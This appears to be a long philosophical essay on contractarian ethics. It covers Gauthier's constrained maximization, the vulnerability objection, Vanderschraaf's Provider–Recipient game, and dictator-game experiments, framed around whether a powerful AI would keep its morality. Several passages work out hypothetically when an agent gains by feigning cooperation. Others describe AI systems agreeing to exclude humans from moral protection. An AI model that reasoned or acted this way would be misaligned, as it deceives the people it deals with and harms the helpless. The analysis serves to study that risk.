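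Constrained maximization involves more than pursuing long-term self-interest. A sensible straightforward maximizer also keeps its word in a repeated game, because it wants the later rounds to go well. But two constrained maximizers who recognize each other will cooperate even in the last round. Gauthier denies that constrained maximization is straightforward maximization "in its most effective disguise" (quoted in MacIntosh, 1989, *Two Gauthiers?*).

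A selfish agent has a reason to be a constrained maximizer if everyone can see at a glance which kind of agent everyone else is. Nobody will cooperate with straightforward maximizers, so they always get the payoff for mutual defection. Constrained maximizers get the same payoff when they meet a straightforward one but the higher payoff for cooperation when they meet each other, so they do better as long as there are others like them.

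The British philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that this assumes people can judge each other's dispositions perfectly. According to Uzan-Milofsky, Gauthier responded with the idea of translucency, which means that others can judge a person's dispositions with reasonable accuracy but not certainty. Constrained maximizers will then sometimes miss a chance to cooperate, and cheats will sometimes fool them, so whether constraint benefits them depends on how often each happens.

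### When constraint pays

Suppose an agent gets 1 for exploiting a partner, 0 for being exploited, *u*″ for mutual cooperation and *u*′ for mutual defection, where *u*″ is larger than *u*′. Dividing the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma used earlier by 5 gives *u*″ = 0.6 and *u*′ = 0.2. Let *r* be the share of constrained agents in the population, *p* the chance that two of them recognize each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a straightforward agent fools a constrained one.

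Everyone can count on *u*′, the payoff when nobody cooperates. A constrained agent gains *u*″ − *u*′ whenever it meets and recognizes another constrained agent, and loses *u*′ whenever a straightforward agent fools it. On average it gets

*u*′ + *rp*(*u*″ − *u*′) − (1 − *r*)*qu*′.

A straightforward agent gains 1 − *u*′ whenever it meets a constrained agent and fools it. On average it gets

*u*′ + *rq*(1 − *u*′).

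Constraint therefore pays when *rp*(*u*″ − *u*′) is greater than *rq*(1 − *u*′) + (1 − *r*)*qu*′. Dividing both sides by *rq*(*u*″ − *u*′) gives Gauthier's condition:

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*′)/(*u*″ − *u*′) + (1 − *r*)*u*′/(*r*(*u*″ − *u*′)).

The fraction (1 − *u*′)/(*u*″ − *u*′) is what an agent could gain by exploiting a partner divided by what it could gain by cooperating. The rest of the right-hand side reflects the loss from being cheated, and it rises as constrained agents become rarer.

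Suppose *u*′ is 1/3, *u*″ is 2/3 and half the population is constrained. The right-hand side is then 2 + 1, so *p*/*q* must exceed 3. If constrained agents recognize each other 60 per cent of the time, straightforward agents must fool them less than 20 per cent of the time. If they are fooled 10 per cent of the time, a constrained agent averages about 0.42 and a straightforward one 0.37. At 30 per cent, the averages are 0.38 and 0.43, so the straightforward agent does better.

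The table shows the value that *p*/*q* must exceed, keeping *u*′ at 1/3.

| Payoff from mutual cooperation (*u*″) | 90% of agents constrained | 50% constrained | 10% constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2.1 | 3 | 11 |
| 1/2 | 4.2 | 6 | 22 |
| 0.35 | 42.2 | 60 | 220 |

Franssen's *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (1994) corrects Gauthier's derivation to allow for accidental exploitation, as when one constrained agent trusts another who has mistaken her for a cheat. Franssen also argues that the derivation works only for a single actor joining a population of simple rule-followers, because it treats everyone else's disposition as fixed when they are supposed to be choosing theirs too. This is a serious objection to a theory of how a whole society could reason its way into morality. It matters less to the question of whether one newcomer, such as an AI, has reason to constrain itself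 among people whose habits are already settled.

Another difficulty is that constrained maximizers cooperate only if they expect cooperation. Mintoff notes that two of them could each wait for the other and never start. Telling them to cooperate with all constrained maximizers doesn't help, because it makes the definition of a constrained maximizer circular. The philosopher Richmond Campbell suggested looking for another trait they share, such as a readiness to return cooperation when they move second.

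The argument also relies on constrained agents excluding cheats. Uzan-Milofsky imagines athletes who agree not to take steroids before a race. If one of them suspects a rival of cheating, he can't take steroids against that rival and stay clean against the rest. She complains that Gauthier says very little about how people would exclude cheats in practice, or what they would lose by doing so.

### Little to gain, or a good disguise

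The bottom row of the table describes an agent that does nearly as well without cooperation as with it. If half the population were constrained and the agent recognized every constrained partner, it would still benefit from constraint only if cheats fooled it less than once in 60 meetings. The required ratio rises without limit as the gain from cooperating shrinks towards zero. The agent works this out from its own payoffs, so the result is the same even if its partners desperately need the cooperation.

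An agent that can hide its disposition has a different reason to cheat. Gauthier's formula uses the same *q* for fooling others and for being fooled, which is reasonable among people of similar ability. Suppose instead that nobody can fool a particular agent, and that it can pass itself off as constrained with probability *s*. It now loses nothing to cheats, and constraint pays if

*p*/*s* > (1 − *u*′)/(*u*″ − *u*′).

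With *u*′ at 1/3 and *u*″ at 2/3, the right-hand side is 2. If partners would recognize the agent's sincerity 90 per cent of the time, it should cheat if its disguise works more than 45 per cent of the time. If the disguise is as convincing as real sincerity, *p*/*s* is 1 and the condition fails whatever the payoffs are, because exploiting a partner is always worth more than cooperating with one. Such an agent could gain a great deal from cooperation and still do better by pretending to cooperate. A good lie detector would change the agent's calculation by lowering *s*, but it would not make the agent care about anyone.

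People who would cooperate however they were treated also pose a problem for Gauthier's argument. By his definition, a constrained maximizer cooperates with them because she expects them to cooperate. But Mintoff points out that Gauthier compares only two dispositions, so the argument can't show that constraint beats every alternative. An agent that cooperated with constrained maximizers and exploited unconditional cooperators would get *u*″ from the constrained maximizers and 1 from the unconditional cooperators. By the standard Gauthier uses to recommend constraint, this disposition is better than constraint.

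### The terms of the bargain

Gauthier also had to say what counts as a fair bargain, and his rule is minimax relative concession. Each party works out the most it could gain from cooperating, and its concession is the fraction of that gain it gives up. The parties choose the agreement in which the largest concession is as small as possible.

Suppose a farmer and a gardener can together dig a well that yields 600 litres a day, and neither could dig one alone. The farmer could use all 600 litres, but the gardener could use only 200. Under Gauthier's rule the farmer gets 450 litres and the gardener 150, so each gives up a quarter of the most they could have used. An equal split would give the gardener more water than she could use.

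The outcome of a bargain depends on what each side would have without an agreement. If the farmer had diverted the gardener's stream the year before, she would be short of water and might settle for very little. Gauthier therefore added a condition he called the Lockean proviso, adapted from John Locke's theory of property. It forbids people to make others worse off than those others would have been without them, except to avoid becoming worse off themselves. The farmer could not use the advantage he gained by diverting the stream to get better terms. But Lehning (1990), in *Right Constraints?*, stresses that Gauthier distinguishes making someone worse off from failing to help. A farmer who had never touched the stream would not break the proviso by letting his neighbour's garden die.

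According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, selfish agents have reason to accept the proviso because people won't reliably keep an agreement if coercion put them in a weak starting position. This is a good reason for someone who needs willing partners, but not for someone strong enough to enforce the terms. The proviso is also meant for people who intend to cooperate, so it offers little to those whom nobody wants as partners. Uzan-Milofsky goes further and argues that Gauthier assumes morality rather than deriving it, because bargainers who all seek mutual advantage have already accepted a good deal of impartiality.

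Gauthier thought that a constrained maximizer should hold out for nearly fair terms, since an agent known to accept any deal better than no cooperation would be easy to exploit. Holding out makes sense when refusing would leave the other side worse off. If the farmer could dig the well alone, the gardener's refusal would only leave her without water.

### Acting on a disposition

Parfit doubted that it would be rational to act on a constraint even if an agent would do best by becoming constrained. In one of his examples, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is still irrational.

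Gauthier argued that constrained maximizers' choices are rational because it is rational to have the disposition that produces them. MacIntosh tests this with a partner who moves second, such as a buyer who has received the goods but hasn't yet paid. Her disposition to keep agreements has already served its purpose, which was to get the seller to trust her. She adopted it out of self-interest, and by the same reasoning she should now drop it and keep the money.

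Gauthier could reply that nobody would trust a disposition the buyer could drop so easily, and that only a permanent one is worth having. MacIntosh agrees that this gives her a reason to want a permanent disposition in advance, but it gives her no reason to be glad that she can't drop it once she has the goods.

MacIntosh thinks Gauthier wavered between two ideas of the disposition. It could be a mechanism, such as a hypnotic command or a very strong habit, that makes people cooperate even when they would rather not. Or it could be a new desire to deal fairly with others who have the same desire, strong enough to outweigh the profit from cheating. On the second reading, which MacIntosh prefers, the buyer pays because she wants to. Her choice is free and rational, but it is no longer a constraint on what she wants.

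This difference matters if an agent later stops needing other people. An agent bound only by a mechanism would have good reason to remove it, if it could, once the mechanism no longer benefited it. An agent that wanted to deal fairly would have no such reason, any more than someone who loves music has a reason to stop enjoying it once it no longer impresses anyone. The desire to deal fairly is close to an internalized norm, though it covers only partners who share that desire.

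### An agreement nobody made

Nobody has ever negotiated morality in the way Gauthier describes. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin had objected in the 1970s that a hypothetical agreement is no agreement at all, not even a weak one. If a man would have sold a painting cheaply on Monday, before learning it was valuable, nobody can make him sell it at that price on Wednesday.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the usual defence, found in *Morals by Agreement*, is that the imaginary bargain is a thought experiment to find out what rationality requires of people who could benefit from agreeing. It isn't supposed to bind anyone as a promise does.

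This answers Dworkin's objection but raises the question of why this thought experiment should count. The result of the bargain depends on whether people know how strong they are and whether the proviso applies. A strong and selfish agent has good reason to prefer a version that favours the strong, or to ignore every version. In 2013 Gauthier argued that living by principles people would have agreed to makes a society as close to a voluntary association as it can be. This is an attractive ideal, but an agent that cares only about its own goals needn't share it. Such an agent could still have a practical reason to follow the terms of a likely bargain, since that avoids haggling and fighting, but only while the other side can make these burdensome.

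Gauthier later changed his mind about much of the theory. According to Uzan-Milofsky, he stopped defending the book in 1993 and came to think that the prisoner's dilemma was the wrong starting point. He turned to the assurance game, in which each player prefers to cooperate as long as the other does, and the difficulty is trusting that the other will.

By 2013 he had also stopped treating the parties as maximizers. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls his new agents Pareto-optimizers, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. They look for outcomes in which no party could do better without another doing worse. From these they choose the one in which the party with the smallest fraction of its possible gain gets as large a fraction as possible. Under this rule the farmer and the gardener would still get 450 and 150 litres, each three quarters of the possible gain.

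The new conception of rationality changes much more, because it makes cooperation part of acting rationally. Gauthier no longer has to derive cooperation from a disposition that benefits the agent, so Parfit's objection applies to less of Gauthier's argument. But Gauthier had promised in the book to persuade straightforward maximizers on their own terms. They can now reply that he has answered a different question from theirs, which was what would best serve their goals.

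### Cooperation and affection

In a late chapter on what he called the liberal individual, Gauthier suggested that people who cooperate on fair terms come to care about one another, especially when they do things together that none of them could do alone. MacIntosh quotes a passage in which Gauthier also expects societies to train people to feel guilty if they cheat. He left such feelings out of his main argument because he wanted it to work on people who didn't have them.

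Gauthier appealed to feelings to answer Glaucon. According to Uzan-Milofsky, he said that the man who misuses the ring of Gyges had only ever seen justice as a necessary restriction. He held that a truly just person's feelings are engaged, so she does what is just because it is just. This describes an internalized norm well, but Uzan-Milofsky argues that nobody can acquire one by calculation alone. Hume had offered a similar account, using sympathy to explain how a useful rule becomes a virtue.

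Gauthier's hope is plausible for people. Colleagues often become friends, and many keep seeing each other after the job ends. But the hope depends on human psychology and on cooperation staying worthwhile long enough for affection to grow. An agent capable of affection might keep it for former partners it no longer needed, but it would have had little chance to develop affection for people if it had never gained much from working with them.

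## What contract theories owe to those with nothing to offer, 1986–2022

Gauthier knew that his theory left some people out. Sugden quotes his concession in *Morals by Agreement* that animals, the unborn and people severely disabled from birth "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". Gauthier didn't think this refuted the theory. In *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, Van Schoelandt (2022) reports that Gauthier advised readers whose moral intuitions conflict with this to ask how much an intuition can count if morality has to be part of rational choice.

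Most philosophers give great weight to what has become known as the vulnerability objection, the charge that morality as mutual advantage gives no protection to those who can contribute nothing, and so can't be an adequate account of justice. Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, distinguishes two ways of being vulnerable, being unable to add to what others produce and being unable to harm them. The second matters because contractarians often treat leaving other people alone as a contribution. If a person couldn't rob or injure anyone, others gain nothing by promising restraint in return.

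Contributing a little isn't enough either. Suppose a man can bake six loaves a week but needs ten to live. If the other bakers include him, they have to supply the remaining four, so each of them would have more bread without him.

The objection is about people who will never be able to help or hurt anyone. Temporary helplessness is much easier for the theory to handle. Van Schoelandt points out that hardly any society has held that people lose their claims to justice every night when they fall asleep. Sleepers wake up, so people who deal with each other repeatedly have good reason not to harm them.

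### Big and Little

In one thought experiment, two men called Big and Little can each make one happy day for himself or give the other man two. If both give, each gets two days, and if neither does, each gets one. So far this is a prisoner's dilemma, and two of Gauthier's constrained maximizers would both give. But Big can also get three happy days by burning Little alive.

Big cares only about himself, so he gives Little's pain no weight and burns him, because three days are better than two. Little could save himself by becoming more useful, since Big would spare a man who could give him four days. If Little could offer only 1.1 days, Big would burn him for 1.2. If Little could offer nothing, Big would burn him for anything more than the one day Big can make alone.

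Gauthier's Lockean proviso doesn't help Little, because Big has no intention of cooperating. Little would do better under the theory of John Rawls, the American philosopher who asked in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Nobody who might turn out to be Little would agree to the burning. But Big knows who he is, and he would see no point in reasoning as if he didn't unless he already cared about fairness.

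Someone who loved Little, and whom Big needed or feared, might also protect him. Some contractarians have suggested that disabled people have moral standing this way, through the providers who love them. Eriksson objects that parents die, and that not everyone finds a friend or partner afterwards. She is also wary of asking vulnerable people to earn support by making a provider feel loved, since the provider could then mistreat them without losing anything.

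### Duties that don't depend on repayment

One response to the objection is to give up reciprocity as the basis of moral standing. Allen Buchanan did so in 1990, when he contrasted justice as reciprocity with what he called subject-centered justice. On the subject-centered view, people have basic rights because of their own characteristics, such as having needs or being able to live a life of their own, whatever they contribute. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum argues that human dignity entitles everyone to a decent minimum of capabilities, such as being able to stay healthy and have relationships. She extends a version of the argument to animals.

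Both theories give Little a claim as strong as Big's, but neither gives Big a reason to respect that claim if he cares only about his own needs and dignity. Nussbaum doesn't really try to persuade someone like him, because she assumes that people already have some compassion and want to live with others on just terms.

The British political philosopher Brian Barry rejected mutual advantage as a basis for justice. His main argument, according to *Justice and Reciprocity* (Lister 2010), is that when power is very unequal, the strong can choose domination instead of cooperation. Any rule the weak prefer to being dominated then counts as mutually beneficial, however unjust it is. Allan Gibbard replied that Barry had overlooked a view between selfishness and impartiality. People might, on principle, treat well those who treat them well, without calculating what they gain. Barry answered that this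 view still excludes anyone with no benefits to return.

Barry's answer is important for the question of whether an AI would keep its morality. Internalizing the norms it learned would make an AI safe for helpless humans only if those norms covered them. An AI could sincerely hold the norm of repaying good with good, keep it when nobody was watching, and still think it owed nothing to people who had nothing to give.

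Lister tries to make reciprocity cover people with nothing to offer by separating those who can't do their share from those who won't. He thinks the point of sharing fairly is to have a relationship in which people recognize each other as equals. An able person who refuses to contribute insults the others, but someone who produces little because of a severe disability doesn't. So Lister makes the duty to share conditional on others doing their part *if they can*. He makes the duties not to kill or torture unconditional, along with the duty to rescue someone from drowning when it takes little sacrifice, because a life or terrible suffering is at stake whatever the relationship. Those are the duties Little needs most. But the argument for sharing has little force for an agent that doesn't want to be anybody's equal.

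Barry's own solution was to require rules that nobody could reasonably reject, an idea he took from T. M. Scanlon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* uses the term narrowly, for the theory in Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Contractualism holds that moral rules are those that can be justified to each person, however powerful or weak. More exactly, an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for free and informed agreement.

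For example, Little can object to a principle that lets the strong burn the weak for fun, because he would lose his life. Big can object to a ban, but he would lose only one happy day, having two instead of three. Little's objection is far stronger, so Big can't reasonably reject the ban. It doesn't matter that Big would win a fight or that Little doesn't have much to trade, because neither fact is a reason to think a principle treats anyone badly.

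An infant, or an adult with a profound cognitive disability, can't object to a principle. Scanlon suggests imagining a trustee who objects on their behalf, by asking what they could reasonably reject if they could understand the question. He includes them partly because they are born to human beings, a tie he thinks gives other humans good reason to treat them as fellow humans. He considers trustees for animals too. On another view he considers, animal pain gives people a reason to prevent it, and ignoring that reason is a moral fault, but one outside the part of morality that concerns what people owe one another.

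The trustee is a way of working out what is owed, and it can't make anyone provide it. In Scanlon's theory, people are moved to do what they owe by the wish to be able to justify themselves to others. He believes everyone has reason to live on such terms, even people who don't feel that wish, and that an amoral person fails to see that reason. He may be right, but Big could ignore it without contradicting himself or failing to get anything he wants. The tie of human birth would mean even less to an agent that wasn't born to humans.

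Eva Feder Kittay, whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, argued in *Love's Labor* (1999) that theories of justice written for independent adults ignore dependents and their carers. For Kittay, the duty to care comes from a relationship in which one person needs care and another is in a position to give it. Carers may be unable to earn a living while they do this, so the rest of society owes them support. Everybody has been some mother's child, and people usually pass on the care they received as babies to someone other than the person who gave it. This is still a kind of reciprocity across generations, and it includes the helpless. But a selfish agent could accept that it had once depended on others and still see no reason to pass anything on.

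The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas treated the newborn baby as the model case of responsibility. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979), he argued that a baby, merely by breathing, obliges those around it to care for it, without any agreement or expectation of return. Jonas also thought that responsibility grows with power, because people are responsible for whatever their actions can preserve or destroy. This is nearly the opposite of Hobbes's view that irresistible power carries a right to rule. If Jonas is right, a being with complete power over humans would owe them more than any human ever has.

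Jonas anticipated the problem of agents who don't care. He called the baby's demand incontrovertible but not irresistible, and noted that people can be deaf to it and some societies have left infants to die. His argument, like Mencius's example of the child at the well, relies on an onlooker who can respond.

It would be unfair to dismiss these theories because they can't persuade Big, just as it would be unfair to dismiss a proof in geometry because someone doesn't care about geometry. But if such a theory is to guide a powerful agent, something else, such as upbringing, evolution or training, has to give the agent the concern that the theory presupposes.

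### Vanderschraaf's Provider–Recipient game

Other philosophers have tried to protect the helpless without assuming that anyone cares about them. Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, argues that the vulnerability objection relies on a hidden premise, the Contribution Requirement, which says that only contributors are owed a share of what cooperation produces. He drops this premise, so the theory requires punishment only for people who could contribute and don't, and leaves open how to treat those who can't.

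Vanderschraaf's Provider–Recipient game is meant to show that selfish people could settle on a rule that includes those with nothing to offer. Eriksson describes the version in Vanderschraaf's book *Strategic Justice* (2019).

1. The players meet in pairs, with new partners every round and no known last round. In each productive pair, one player is the provider, who has a good to divide, and the other is the recipient. Most people play both roles at different times.
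2. An active recipient can accept or refuse the provider's offer, and refusing destroys the good for both of them. An inactive recipient, such as someone who is seriously ill, can do nothing, so the provider is in effect playing a dictator game.
3. Everyone starts out innocent. A provider is supposed to offer half to an innocent partner and nothing to a guilty one. Anyone who offers an innocent partner less than half becomes guilty.
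4. An active recipient is supposed to accept any offer from an innocent provider and refuse any offer from a guilty one, however generous.

People who are inactive all their lives never make an offer, so they can never become guilty, and every provider who meets them is supposed to give them half. They can't punish a provider who refuses, but his later partners do, by refusing his offers when he provides and giving him nothing when he receives.

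An example with illustrative numbers shows how strong this deterrent can be. Suppose the first portions of the good matter most, with value rising as the square root of the amount, so that the whole is worth 1 and half is worth about 0.71. A player who always follows the rules gets 0.71 a round, whether as provider or recipient. Now suppose one partner in ten is helpless, and a provider who is never helpless himself keeps everything from one of them. He gains 0.29 once. From then on he gets nothing as a recipient and nothing when he provides for an active partner, because active partners refuse his offers. He still gets 1 whenever he provides for a helpless partner, which averages 0.05 a round if he is the provider half the time. He loses 0.66 in every later round for a single gain of 0.29, so he will share if the weight *w* he puts on the next round is at least about 0.31.

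The game also explains why people might want such a rule. Most will be ill at some point and would like a share when they are. Vanderschraaf considers an unusually unlucky person, who meets only inactive recipients whenever he is the provider. Eriksson reports that even this person does better under universal sharing than under sharing only among the active, if he is inactive more than 29.29% of the time.

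A simplified calculation gives the same figure. It uses the values above but leaves out the rounds in which he is an active recipient. Under universal sharing he gets 0.7071 in every remaining round. If providers share only with active recipients, he gets 1 when he provides and 0 when he is inactive. So universal sharing is better for him if he provides in less than 70.71 per cent of these rounds and is inactive in more than 29.29 per cent. Over ten rounds, he would get about 7.1 with universal sharing. Without it, he would get 6 if he were ill for four rounds and 8 if he were ill for two.

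The rule about refusing offers is the weakest part of the scheme. A recipient who turns down a generous offer from a guilty provider gives up something valuable to punish a wrong done to somebody else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) notes that policing norms often leaves the enforcer worse off, and that groups may therefore need members willing to accept that loss for the good of the rest.

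### Why providers might prefer another rule

Eriksson accepts that the game gives people good reason to share with those who are temporarily ill, and even with those who contribute much less than others. But she objects that the players have a third option, sharing with everyone except the permanently inactive. They would still be insured against their own illnesses, and the same goods would go to fewer people. With the numbers above, every provider would gain 0.29 each time he met someone who could never contribute. Since it is usually easy to tell who is permanently and severely disabled, selfish providers could apply this rule and would prefer it.

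The punishments don't help, because people have to decide what to punish. Eriksson says almost any behaviour can survive among selfish agents with the right punishments, and the Stanford Encyclopedia warns that if people are willing to police norms, they can stabilize any norm, good or bad. The players could just as well treat anyone who *shared* with the permanently disabled as guilty. Carole Pateman and Charles Mills have argued that real social contracts worked in a similar way, as agreements among men about women and among white people about everyone else.

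Eriksson considers several proposals for counting the permanently vulnerable as contributors. Whether an impairment prevents someone from working depends partly on how society is arranged, since a person who can't walk is much less disabled where there are ramps. But selfish people will pay for ramps only if they get back more than the ramps cost. Some philosophers have suggested that disabled people contribute by trusting others, which makes society more trusting. Eriksson answers that able-bodied people can do that too, and that disabled people vary in temperament like everyone else. Counting obedience to the law as a contribution would include more people, but providers wouldn't pay someone to refrain from crimes he couldn't commit. Each proposal would include some of the people Gauthier excluded, but not those with the least to offer.

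Sugden reaches a similar conclusion from his Mutual Aid Game, which models the workmen's collection. In each round one worker, chosen at random, falls ill. The others are supposed to pay him if he is in good standing, and a worker who fails to pay loses his own standing until he next contributes as he should. The rule can last even if the group always counts members who can never pay as in good standing, provided there aren't too many of them. Sugden argues that including them still wouldn't be mutually advantageous. He imagines such practices growing out of private understandings between two people, as when two farmers help with each other's harvest, and no such understanding would arise between someone who could give aid and someone who couldn't.

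Once people have, out of humanity, extended a rule's protection to the helpless, self-interest helps keep the rule in place, because anyone who breaks it loses its protection. This plausibly explains how a decent majority could bind a selfish minority. It requires a decent majority at the start and enough decent people later to resist a proposal to change the rule.

Vanderschraaf replied to Sugden by considering how his own theory might incorporate Hume's laws of humanity. That would bring the two closer together, but it would also weaken the game's appeal, which was that it seemed to protect the helpless without relying on anyone's kindness.

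Another complaint is that Vanderschraaf's game doesn't meet the original objection, which was that justice requires equal basic concern for everyone in every situation. Vanderschraaf shows only that selfish people could protect the helpless in some situations. Van Schoelandt separates three charges: that mutual advantage can't protect the vulnerable, that it can't guarantee their protection, and that it probably won't protect them. He thinks the game answers the first. He concedes the second, and says defenders of mutual advantage must argue that a theory of justice shouldn't have to guarantee this protection. The third depends on the circumstances, and he recommends studying which ones make inclusion more likely.

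Vanderschraaf worries that his theory might include too much. Once contributing is no longer required, a society could extend the benefits of justice to embryos and some animals. He expects that communities would in practice stop at human beings, because everyone can easily see that boundary. This is a reasonable prediction about humans, but a community of some other kind of agent might find it just as easy to see a boundary that excludes humans.

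Eriksson thinks the theory may work better as an explanation of why people feel they should share with the vulnerable. For our ancestors, keeping track of who was permanently disabled and who would recover may have used more resources than it saved, so a general tendency to share could have evolved even though some recipients never gave anything back. The resulting feelings could easily outlast their usefulness, as Hume thought rules do. But an agent without those feelings, and with better information about who will recover, would have no reason to share so widely.

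### One provider, or providers who agree

The helpless are safe in Vanderschraaf's game because providers need other people who can punish them for not sharing. Suppose a single provider makes everything, never falls ill, and meets only helpless partners. It gets 0.71 a round by sharing and 1 by keeping everything. Nobody can refuse its offers, and it never needs one itself. Valuing future rounds gives it no reason to share, as in any repeated game against partners who can't punish.

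A provider that needs nothing from others can still be held to the rule if enough of its partners are active and will destroy the good when it mistreats the helpless ones. A provider that keeps everything then gets 1 from each round with a helpless partner and nothing from the rest. If half its partners are helpless, it averages 0.5, which is less than the 0.71 it would get by sharing, so a patient provider will share with everyone. If 80 per cent are helpless, it averages 0.8 and does better by keeping everything, as it does whenever the helpless share is above about 71 per cent.

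Those active partners would have to be willing to destroy their own half to defend somebody else's. The provider could instead offer to share with them but not with the helpless. They would still get 0.71, and the provider would get more. They would have no reason to refuse unless they cared about the helpless or expected to become helpless themselves.

Having many providers doesn't solve this problem if all of them gain from leaving the same people out. A group of powerful AI systems could punish one another effectively and still agree that humans don't count. If each system expected to break down sometimes and wanted help when it did, the group might adopt a rule protecting every helpless party. But a rule that covered only broken-down AI systems would give them the same insurance, and they could easily tell those systems from humans.

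## How people behave when no one can reward or punish them: experiments since the 1980s

A provider who meets a helpless recipient in Vanderschraaf's game is in effect playing a dictator game. If he is selfish and sure that nobody will find out, he keeps everything. Since the 1980s economists have put many thousands of people in roughly this position, and most have given something away.

### Dividing money with a stranger

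In 2011 the economist Christoph Engel pooled more than 20,000 decisions from dictator games. The people dividing the money gave away 28 per cent of it on average, and only 36 per cent of them gave nothing.

The sums are usually small, so giving costs people little. In *Paying 1 or nothing in dictator games*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2024) asked 1,195 people online to divide £1. Some divided real money, some had a one in ten chance of being paid, and some divided imaginary money. Average giving didn't differ significantly between the groups. People may be as generous with real money as they say they are, or £1 may be so little that giving half of it away is no real sacrifice.

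The recipient can't respond, but the experimenter usually knows who gave what. In the early 1990s the economist Elizabeth Hoffman and her colleagues designed a version in which not even the experimenter knew. They gave each dictator an unmarked envelope, which in most cases held ten one-dollar bills and ten blank slips of paper. The dictator opened it inside a large cardboard box, kept any ten of the 20 pieces and sealed the rest in the envelope, so that all the envelopes felt equally thick. A few envelopes had held only blank slips from the start, so a recipient who got no money couldn't be sure that a dictator had kept it all.

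Two thirds of the 36 dictators gave nothing, and only four gave $3 or more. In an ordinary version of the game, about a fifth had given at least $4. Hoffman and her colleagues concluded that most giving in these games comes from concern about what others will think. That fits Glaucon's view of human nature fairly well, though a third of the dictators gave something, including one who gave $9.

### Changing the choices

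Most dictator games let people give money but not take it. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) tested both giving and taking with students in Maryland. Each player had $5, and the dictator had another $5 to divide. Some dictators could also take money from the other player. In a final version, both players first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

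| What the dictator could do | Dictators who gave money | Average result for the other player |
|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 71% | gained $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 35% | gained $0.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take up to $5 | 10% | lost $2.48 |
| Give up to $5 or take up to $5, all money earned | 6% | lost $1.00 |

When List added an option to take money from the other player, half as many people gave. Someone who gives $1 because she cares how much the other player ends up with should still give $1, since she can still choose to. The people who stopped giving may have given in the first version mainly to avoid making the meanest choice available, and giving nothing may have seemed decent enough once they could have taken money instead. Engel's analysis found no significant effect of a taking option, but FORRT, a network that tracks replications, lists in its *Dictator games* record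 a 2014 re-analysis by Zhang and Ortmann that found an effect in the same direction as List's.

In the last row, two thirds of the dictators neither gave nor took anything, and only 13 out of 47 took money that the other player had earned. So most people who felt no duty to share still left a stranger's earnings alone. This is encouraging, because if the worry is what the strong might do to the weak, restraint matters more than giving.

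People also behave worse when they can avoid knowing whether they are hurting someone. In an experiment that Dana, Weber and Kuang reported in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, dictators chose between $6 and $5 for themselves. When they knew that taking $6 would leave the other person with $1 instead of $5, about three quarters took $5. Other dictators saw only their own payoffs and didn't know whether taking $6 would hurt the other person. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44 per cent chose without clicking.

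*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people and found that 40 per cent avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid this information than when they were given it.

Not all of this ignorance is an excuse, though. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports rates of ignorance from 16 to 73 per cent across 14 studies of this design. Ignorance is much less common when people have to choose it actively, or when they decide about the information on one screen and the money on the next, so some participants may not have been paying attention.

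### Chips at a bus stop

Everyone in these experiments knew that a researcher was studying them. Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer avoided this by running the dictator game on people waiting alone at bus stops in Las Vegas. According to the blog post *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?*, one actor stood nearby talking on the phone. A second told the subject he was late for a ride to the airport and gave away $20 in casino chips he had no time to cash. With some subjects, he added that they could split the chips with the man on the phone however they wanted.

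None of the 60 people in these two groups gave the man a single chip. If one person in 20 had been inclined to share, there would have been only about a 5 per cent chance of finding no givers among 60 people. A third group, recruited openly for a study and given envelopes to keep their choices private, did give some chips away. In the abstract reprinted by Decision Science News, Winking and Mizer suggest that laboratory experiments may greatly exaggerate how often people are generous in ordinary life.

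Readers of the forum LessWrong raised a good objection in a discussion also titled *Are all dictator game results artifacts?*. The man on the phone was a stranger who happened to be nearby, and the subject would have had to interrupt his call to share the money. In the laboratory, the other person has also given up an afternoon, and the researcher has paired the two of them. Few people think that someone who finds $20 has a duty to split it with a passerby. The Las Vegas result therefore shows that people don't share windfalls with strangers unprompted, but it is weak evidence about whether they would wrong them.

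An experimental game may itself create the generosity it measures. In *Collective Action in Action*, Gurven and Winking compared games with daily life among the Tsimane, who farm and forage in lowland Bolivia. How much people gave in the games was not reliably related to how they shared food, joined in communal work or contributed to a feast.

### Cooperating once

A one-shot prisoner's dilemma, unlike a dictator game, puts the two people in equal positions. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 1,993 people. The two main ones used eight versions of the game with different payoffs. Depending on the version, British students cooperated between 28 and 49 per cent of the time, and workers recruited online cooperated between 40 and 60 per cent of the time. When other online workers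 played only one version each, the range was 47 to 64 per cent.

A player who cared only about money would defect in every version. But only a quarter of the students did that, while 8 per cent always cooperated and the rest cooperated in some versions and defected in others. Most consistently, people cooperated more when mutual cooperation paid much better than mutual defection. In *Risk and Temptation*, Mengel (2018) had concluded from earlier studies that the risk of being exploited best explained differences between one-shot games. Gächter and colleagues no longer found a significant effect of risk when they left out games that didn't meet the strict definition of a prisoner's dilemma, including those in which a pair could earn at least as much by one player exploiting the other as by both cooperating.

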